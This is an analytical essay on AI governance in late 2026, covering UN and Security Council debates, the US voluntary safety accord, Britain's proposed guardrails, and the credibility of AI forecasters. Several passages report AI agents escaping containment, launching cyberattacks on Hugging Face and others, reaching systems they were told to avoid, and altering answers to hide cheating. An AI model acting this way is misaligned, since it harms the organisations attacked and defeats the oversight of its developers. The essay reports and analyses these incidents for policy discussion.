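Two later events took up parts of the appeal. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something serious goes wrong. On 23 November the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the appeal. Ranne has an obvious interest in saying so because the appeal was her own president's initiative, but the Paris pledges do closely match two of its demands.

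The Security Council met on 23 September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members.

Bengio and Altman both made their cases to the UN Security Council without relying on the word "superintelligence". Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, argued mainly from recent events. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the ambassadors AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Altman warned of a future risk, saying "We could lose control of the future to AI",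 as reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

France, which convened the meeting, gave a more conventional reason for bringing AI before the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This concern about how people might use AI would justify a meeting even if no system ever escaped control. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, added that AI development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

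Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, cited AI executives' warnings as a reason for governments to act. He said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (quoted by Borenstein and Peltz). Few official statements credit the laboratories' warnings so openly.

Mentions of AI in the UN General Assembly debate are a broader measure of attention, but much harder to interpret. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements that year, compared with only five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the increase reflects four years of AI news of every kind. The count also includes any mention of AI, so it doesn't separate leaders who feared extinction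 from those who spoke only about its uses in medicine.

### The accord of 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, along with the order on the new name, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are to be independent and that the companies also agreed to guard against their systems gaining unintended access to other systems. That last term closely matches what happened in the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

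Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord between Trump and the tech companies is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation later. Until Congress acts, a company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment but not a fine. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

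Trump had explained his reasoning at the UN a week earlier, saying, "Every major new technology brings challenges, and super intelligence is no exception," AFP reported. He was treating AI as the latest in a series of technologies with manageable problems. So the accord seems to be about present systems and their near successors, despite the name used for the technology in it. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and backed the rapid building of data centres despite local objections, according to The Straits Times.

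On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Carter reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its other members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The force's purpose is not clear from its membership, since officials in these posts might be concerned with competition from China, attacks by AI agents or the economy.

The force's name is not evidence either way, because the renaming order would have changed "AI Force" to "Super Intelligence Force" anyway. A researcher who measured policy attention by counting the phrase in federal documents would find a surge in October 2026, even if officials were thinking no more than before about machines that far exceed human ability.

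### China's and Britain's warnings in November

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), that explicitly linked present systems to future ones. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

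An essay in a party journal can show which ideas the leadership considers acceptable, but it does not require any ministry to act. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had called for equal attention to development and security, according to Shang and Tan. The essay emphasizes danger more than Fu did. It could be an early sign of stricter policy or an attempt to present China as the responsible power while the United States rejects global rules.

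Britain went further on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. His reason was that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is the research reading of the precursor claim, and Burnham based a national policy on it. He did not mention superintelligence, and his argument does not depend on it.

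His main source was a letter from AISI's director and research director, dated the day before. According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in present methods. These claims about safety techniques are alarming only if much more capable systems are on the way.

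The letter cited AI's growing part in AI research as evidence that such systems are coming. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. This figure shows how heavily the company relies on agents, but not how much of the research they could do unaided. Burnham said it looked as if AI development "could involve little or no human at all", though twelve days earlier OpenAI had described humans as still central to it. He said only that the world could be approaching that moment, a qualification that readers of the headlines could easily have missed.

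Burnham proposed international agreement on four guardrails:

- people can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. None of this yet restricts AI developers. The only bill in the announcement is on cyber security. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent but did not say what would happen to one that refused.

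### One premise, opposite policies

Burnham and Trump both expect AI to become far more powerful. People who share that expectation can support different policies, depending on what they see as the main danger. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States at the Security Council, did not deny that people worry about controlling AI, but he said such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance (quoted by Borenstein and Peltz).

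| Speaker | Main danger | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham | AI that improves itself beyond human control | International guardrails and independent checks |
| Trump and Kratsios | Falling behind China, or submitting to foreign control | Voluntary standards, more data centres, no global regulator |
| Bengio | Companies racing without a way to make AI safe | Licences for frontier AI |
| Delangue | Powerful AI in too few hands | Open-source tools and compulsory disclosure |

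People drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face attack. Delangue's company was the victim, yet he warned the Council against fear-based stories about AI and said that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, so that defenders everywhere could learn from them. Delangue's business is based on open-source AI, so he stood to gain from this advice, though it may still be good. At the same meeting, Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

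A government can also fear both that nobody can yet control very powerful AI and that a rival would dominate by building it first. Such a government should prefer everyone to slow down, but it may still race if it thinks it would be the only one to stop. A way to check that others had slowed down too would change its choice. Amodei's proposals to the Council addressed this problem. Xinhua reports that he suggested narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluation systems that would let states verify one another's promises.

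The United States and China have taken a small step of this kind. Days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Bessent said that the two countries had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The United States, which had rejected global governance most firmly, thus accepted a bilateral arrangement on accidents with existing systems.

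According to Shang and Tan, Russia's representative told the Council that human control of AI was the first requirement but that each state should set its own controls. He accepted the goal of restraint but rejected the international rules that campaigners usually say it requires.

### Whether laws on present harms stalled

The distraction hypothesis predicts that governments will do less about AI's present harms when superintelligence is in the news. Its supporters can fairly cite the Bletchley summit. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and researchers signed a letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity" because it concentrated on speculative risks while workers and communities already faced real ones. A two-day summit has limited places and sessions, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others.

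Legislatures can address more issues at once, and their record gives the hypothesis less support. Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, negotiators agreed on the European Union's AI Act, which covers ordinary uses such as hiring and credit as well as the most capable general-purpose models. During 2023, members of the European Parliament had strengthened the rules on general-purpose models and kept those on ordinary uses.

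California provides a closer comparison, because the same legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of law:

| Date | Catastrophic risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes Senate Bill 1047, on the most powerful models | He signs more than a dozen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes |
| September to October 2025 | He signs Senate Bill 53, on frontier models | Two weeks later he signs Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots |

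Senate Bill 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Legislators passed it in the same session as a law on catastrophic risks, which suggests that concern about those risks had not distracted them from present harms. Federal legislators also continued to address present harms. On 28 October 2025, six days after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, a group of US senators introduced a bill to keep children away from AI companions.

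Not every law on present harms moved forward. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed their law against algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026, but the debate was mainly about the cost and difficulty of compliance and had little to do with extinction. In Congress, the greater threat to laws on chatbots came from proposals to stop states from regulating AI at all. Those proposals would also have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk, which gave campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic risk a common opponent. The Senate rejected one such proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

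This record makes it hard to defend the strong form of the hypothesis, in which attention to one kind of harm drives out attention to the other. A weaker form, that laws on present harms would have come sooner or gone further if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, could still be true. California is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily add two more on AI. Congress passes far fewer, so crowding out is more likely there.

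Warnings about superintelligence do not seem to have distracted American politicians from voters' worries in the autumn of 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. In the preceding two months, resignations, UN speeches and a proposed ban had kept superintelligence in the headlines. Campaign promises are easy to make, though, and the better test will come in 2027, when a new Congress chooses which AI bills get a vote.

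In Britain, Burnham warned about self-improving AI in the same announcement that set out measures against present dangers. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week that had apparently used AI tools, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the government promised to consider extending its rules to public services. The Budget had provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Without a breakdown of that sum, nobody can tell whether money for future risks displaced money for present ones. A budget with separate lines for each would be among the best evidence on the distraction hypothesis.

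### Rival causes, and what sequence can prove

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread appeared on 8 September, and within two weeks world leaders were appealing for control of AI. Several other causes fit the same dates, so the timing alone does not establish that the thread led to the appeals.

AI agents had been causing problems since the spring. OpenAI's agents were involved in a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software components, and in July they carried out about 17,600 actions over five days in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests (all three from Stanciuc). On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, one of the appeal's original signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. These incidents explain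 the appeal better than Coxon's thread does, because the appeal lists them first among its reasons.

The diplomatic calendar also explains much of the timing. The General Assembly holds its main debate every September, and leaders like to have something to announce there. The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly, and it was France's turn. Some of the apparently sudden concern may therefore have been building since July, with leaders voicing it when these meetings gave them an occasion.

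The US accord probably had different causes. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were angry about data centres and expected AI to eliminate jobs. At the signing, he promised that technology companies would benefit the places where they build. He had also just dismissed warnings of extinction at the UN, so they probably did not persuade him directly. They may still have contributed indirectly if they made voters or companies more eager for a visible safeguard.

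Comparing countries helps narrow down the causes. American elections cannot explain why the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and Moldova signed an appeal, and local opposition to American data centres cannot explain Burnham's speech. The agents' attacks and the laboratories' warnings were known in all these places, and are the only listed causes that could have operated everywhere. But these two are especially hard to separate because the people giving the warnings used the attacks as their main evidence.

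The order of events is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. AISI's letter of 29 November cannot have prompted the plan Burnham announced to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, because Miliband had already told the Security Council on 23 September that Britain would do so and that it wanted a single set of global standards. The letter may still have affected the plan's content, since Miliband is not reported to have mentioned self-improving AI, which was Burnham's main argument by November.

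Dated drafts of the appeal could answer more of these questions than any list of public events. If Stubb and Støre were already circulating the appeal in August, Coxon's thread did not prompt it, although the thread may have made other leaders quicker to sign. If the first draft cited only the Hugging Face attack and the sentence about scientists and executives was added later, the warnings probably changed how the leaders justified a decision they had already made.

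## Credibility: past forecasts, motives and the fear of false alarms

Nobody can yet check the claim that today's AI leads to superintelligence, so people who make it are asking others to trust their judgment. Critics reply that these people have been wrong before, that they profit from the claim, and that false alarms will teach the public to ignore later warnings. Their forecasting record is mixed, since forecasts of what AI could do have lately been too cautious, while forecasts of the harm it would cause have often been too early.

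### GPT-2 and other early alarms

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

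Critics have a fair case that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. The full model did no notable damage, and OpenAI's caution can't fully explain this, because two graduate students published their own copy of the model in August. But OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It was also warning about misuse by people, and did not present GPT-2 as a step towards a machine that would escape control. Much of the press reported that the model was "too dangerous to release", presenting a precaution as a prediction. Critics who say that the same people are sounding the alarm again are partly right, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI then.

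OpenAI correctly predicted that machines would soon write convincing text, but misjudged how soon this would do damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, made a similar error in a 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly everything right, but one of the exceptions was his prediction that AI-generated propaganda would increase.

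In his best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. Ball reports in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the magazine Prospect, that Hinton told the BBC on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, that Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction was "not unreasonable". On 10 September, in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* on the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) used the failed jobs forecast as an argument against those who warn about AI now. The forecast is a reason to doubt Hinton's sense of how fast AI changes workplaces, but it is much weaker evidence about whether developers can control the systems they build.

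Harm is harder to forecast than capability because it also depends on who uses a system and how well others defend themselves. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes by prompting precautions. But anyone whose warning proved wrong could claim this, so the claim needs evidence that the precautions worked, and for GPT-2 there is little. Some warnings have proved correct. Safety researchers had argued for years that AI agents trained to succeed might pursue goals that nobody intended, and in 2026 OpenAI's models did so when they attacked Hugging Face.

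### Capability forecasts

O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-20th century. He argues that this shifting timeline helps the industry because the goal is always near enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability.

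More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

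| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
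| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (Todd and most forecasters) | None so far |

In the last row, the only one about AI's effects on society, the cautious forecast was right. The warners would seem too timid to someone who looked only at the first five rows, and alarmist to someone who looked only at the last.

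Todd chose which forecasts to score and has an interest in the result, because critics accused him of falling for company hype when he argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But he also admits his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

The pattern is weaker over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast of FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill and too high on a popular programming test, where they predicted 88% and the best score was 81%. The large underestimates therefore come mostly from 2026 and from mathematics, where AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. Beating a benchmark forecast also doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because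 Newport's objection that important innovations are missing is compatible with every result in the table.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI, written so that people could check the prediction. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a forecast, but called for more precise wording and some earlier milestones so that outsiders could judge the forecast before the deadline.

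### The moving dates of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Within a year of publication, newspapers were reporting that the group had pushed back its dates.

The AI Futures Project did move its forecasts later after AI 2027, but the press exaggerated the change. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains of substantial errors in several articles, including one in the Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". It explains that some of the coverage compared the date the forecasters had thought most likely with their new medians, and that four newspapers attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo.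 It also concedes that the project had not displayed its old medians prominently.

A forecaster's most likely year can be much earlier than the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in each of the next three years, and 30% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029. This person could write a scenario called "2027" and state a median of 2029 without contradicting themselves. Lifland said in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his co-authors had tried to make the main events of their scenario the most likely ones, though they knew many of the details were improbable.

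That is a sound defence of the forecast but a weaker defence of the title, because few readers of a scenario named after a year will look up the probability distribution behind it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment published in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The authors later raised this figure to about 75%. The scenario reached superintelligence some 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this would take about 51 months (33 / 0.65), until the middle of 2029. The scenario's forecast of OpenAI's 2025 revenue was slightly too low ($18 billion, against an actual figure of about $20 billion), but its forecast for the programming test was too high by more than ten points. One of the graphs accompanying the scenario also contained an error that made progress look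 faster than the authors' own model implied.

Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians more than a year earlier, mainly because AI agents were improving at programming faster than the forecasters had expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

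| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The November milestone is the more demanding one, so Lifland's expectations moved by more than four years in ten months. Forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, and these revisions went in both directions, which counts against the suspicion that the authors keep postponing a doomsday to avoid embarrassment. But a date that can move so far so quickly is a poor basis for anyone else's plans. Even under the most aggressive version of the project's model, the speed-up that METR's report implied had less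 than a 4% chance of happening, and the authors are still working out why. The error was to expect slower progress, as in most of Todd's misses.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves indispensable, because only people who understand the danger seem fit to manage it. Managing it then appears to require enormous investment, light regulation and decisions by a few experts. He adds that a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary measures such as profit. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" and the companies' safety work "elaborate safety theatre".

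Ball, a science writer, puts more of the blame on the audience. He complains that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who build a technology must know best. He does not accuse them of lying, but thinks the industry has promoted its own genius so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe in it. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* describes the talk of future AI as a three-year branding exercise by people who ask politicians for regulation while fighting it in practice.

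AI companies may have spread the idea of superintelligence and profited from it, but they didn't invent it, which weakens the claim that the industry imposed it. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom's book came out more than a year before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan and Ball both recount much of this history themselves.

Warnings of extinction also look like poor advertising to the public. They came last in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and few businesses tell customers that their product might kill them. Investors may respond differently, since a technology powerful enough to be dangerous may also sound powerful enough to be worth a fortune. The charge that the warnings are marketing is therefore more plausible for what companies tell investors and governments than for what they tell voters.

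A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence but does not make it false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, listeners learn nothing about the danger from the warning. Outsiders can compare what interested parties predicted about capability with what happened, but no comparable record exists for extinction. By Todd's scoring, company leaders' capability forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters with nothing to sell, so anyone who had dismissed the leaders' forecasts as hype would have been misled.

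Amodei acknowledges that his warnings have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (trying to shape rules in a company's own favour). Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not think that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can ever align. Karpf observes that Amodei's strong concern did not lead him to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

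### Resignations and a training delay

A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic after about two months. The theory that warnings are sales talk does not explain these cases well.

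Such sacrifices show that people are sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful are also more likely to join an AI laboratory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,386 laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) kept their jobs. They are well informed, but their signatures do not amount to 1,386 independent opinions.

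Companies can make sacrifices too. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

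It will do very little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The delay is only about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Lifland expects this promise to matter more. If the company kept to it throughout a rapid take-off, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan for a slowdown to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving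 near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

It isn't clear that the announcement hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible might well choose a visible delay that investors liked and barely affected its research.

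Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks could be enough to improve both even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The episode is modest evidence that Anthropic will accept some risk of falling behind. A longer pause, or one that continued after a rival had overtaken the company, would be much harder to explain as marketing.

### How far people trust the companies

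Americans place little trust in the people who run technology companies. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports a Pew Research Center survey from November 2026 in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the AI companies. Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

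These polls measure whether people like or trust the companies, not whether they believe the companies' warnings. Someone who thinks tech leaders are selfish could dismiss a warning of extinction as a sales pitch, or could believe it because selfish people don't usually criticise their own products. The 33% figure would be the same in either case. It also covers tech leaders in general, so opinions of Amodei and Altman may be higher or lower.

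Participants in the Engagious focus groups responded better to an account of the Hugging Face attack than to quotations from company heads, which hints that dismissal is the more common reaction. A campaigner who needs to reach people who distrust the industry would therefore do better to cite events than quote executives.

### False alarms in other fields

The most thorough tests of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings have been on tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

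*Cry Wolf Effect?* (JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019) reports a later survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, with a different result. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But the survey relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, which are less reliable than casualty counts. Simmons and Sutter's method has a different weakness, because places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some damage but do not make most people stop listening to warnings.

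Failing to warn can also damage credibility. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it had raised false alarms or missed real tornadoes. A cautious AI researcher who says nothing about a danger that then arrives may lose as much credibility as one who warned too early.

Tornado warnings are easier to check than warnings about superintelligence. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so. Residents hear many of them, and they know that tornadoes exist because some of the warnings come true. The best-known warnings of extinction from AI either have no date, like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, or have a date that has not yet passed. They give the public nothing to check, so they can't turn out to be false alarms in the same way.

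No published study appears to have measured people's trust in an AI forecaster before and after a failed prediction. Pew's polls provide some indirect evidence. If three years of warnings without a catastrophe had worn the public out, one might expect general concern about AI to have fallen since 2023, but it has hardly changed. However, new products and incidents could have kept concern up while trust in the people giving the warnings declined.

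### What a quiet period should do to belief

How much credibility a warner deserves to lose when nothing happens can be calculated. Imagine a warner who gives a disaster a 10% chance by a certain date and a sceptic who gives it no chance at all. A listener starts out thinking that either is equally likely to be right. The date passes without a disaster. The sceptic had given this outcome 100% and the warner had given it 90%, so by Bayes' rule the listener's belief in the warner should become

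0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%.

The quiet period has lowered belief in the warner by less than three points, because the warner expected it too. Headlines such as "The world didn't end" present it as a refutation, but it is hardly evidence against the warner.

Now suppose that the two had disagreed about a milestone, for instance whether AI would do a certain kind of research unaided by the same date. The warner gave it 80% and the sceptic 20%. If AI misses the milestone, belief in the warner falls to

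0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%.

| What the two predicted | Outcome | Belief in the warner, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster: warner 10%, sceptic 0% | No disaster | 47% |
| Disaster: warner 50%, sceptic 0% | No disaster | 33% |
| Disaster: warner 99%, sceptic 0% | No disaster | 1% |
| Milestone: warner 80%, sceptic 20% | Missed | 20% |
| Milestone: warner 80%, sceptic 20% | Reached | 80% |

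About thirteen quiet periods in a row, each with its own 10% warning, would damage a warner's credibility as much as that one missed milestone. This is reassuring for honest warners and frustrating for their critics, who can reasonably object that a 10% warning is almost impossible to discredit. Forecasting a milestone avoids this problem because both sides risk their credibility. If AI reaches the milestone, the sceptic loses exactly as much as the warner would have lost from a miss.

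The case for precautions can also still hold after a quiet period, when no disaster has occurred. A listener who half believes the warner's 10% forecast starts with a 5% chance of disaster. If the warner repeats the 10% forecast after a quiet period, the listener's figure only falls to 4.7%. By comparison, it would be 2% after AI missed a predicted milestone and 8% after AI reached one.

Those last two figures depend on the assumption that a warner's views on capability and disaster are linked, so that being right about capability makes them more credible about disaster. The record of GPT-2, radiologists and AI propaganda gives reason to doubt this. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still misjudge whether AI will harm anyone. A warner who wants to be credible about harm therefore needs to make forecasts about harm, such as how often AI agents will break into systems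 that their developers told them to leave alone.

The same method also applies to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028. If a reader starts out thinking that a forecaster and a sceptic who says 5% are equally likely to be right, and no such AI arrives by then, the reader's belief in the forecaster would fall from 50% to about 41% if the forecaster had said 35%, and to about 27% if the forecaster had said 65%. The project's forecasts for 2027 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable but could become an excuse for a miss. The project estimates that a delay like Anthropic's changes the date by only a few days, so such a delay could not explain a miss of a year.

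### Wording a warning

The credibility of people who warn about AI depends on what listeners think they predicted. If someone puts the risk at 10% but the audience hears "AI will kill us by 2030", and 2030 passes without catastrophe, the audience's belief in that person will fall to 1%, as in the third row of the table. It is safer to state the probability and the calendar year together. One retelling changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", an error that "by 2036" would have made less likely.

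The claim that "AI could cause human extinction" avoids this problem but conveys very little. It is compatible with a chance of one in three or one in a million, so no outcome can count for or against the speaker.

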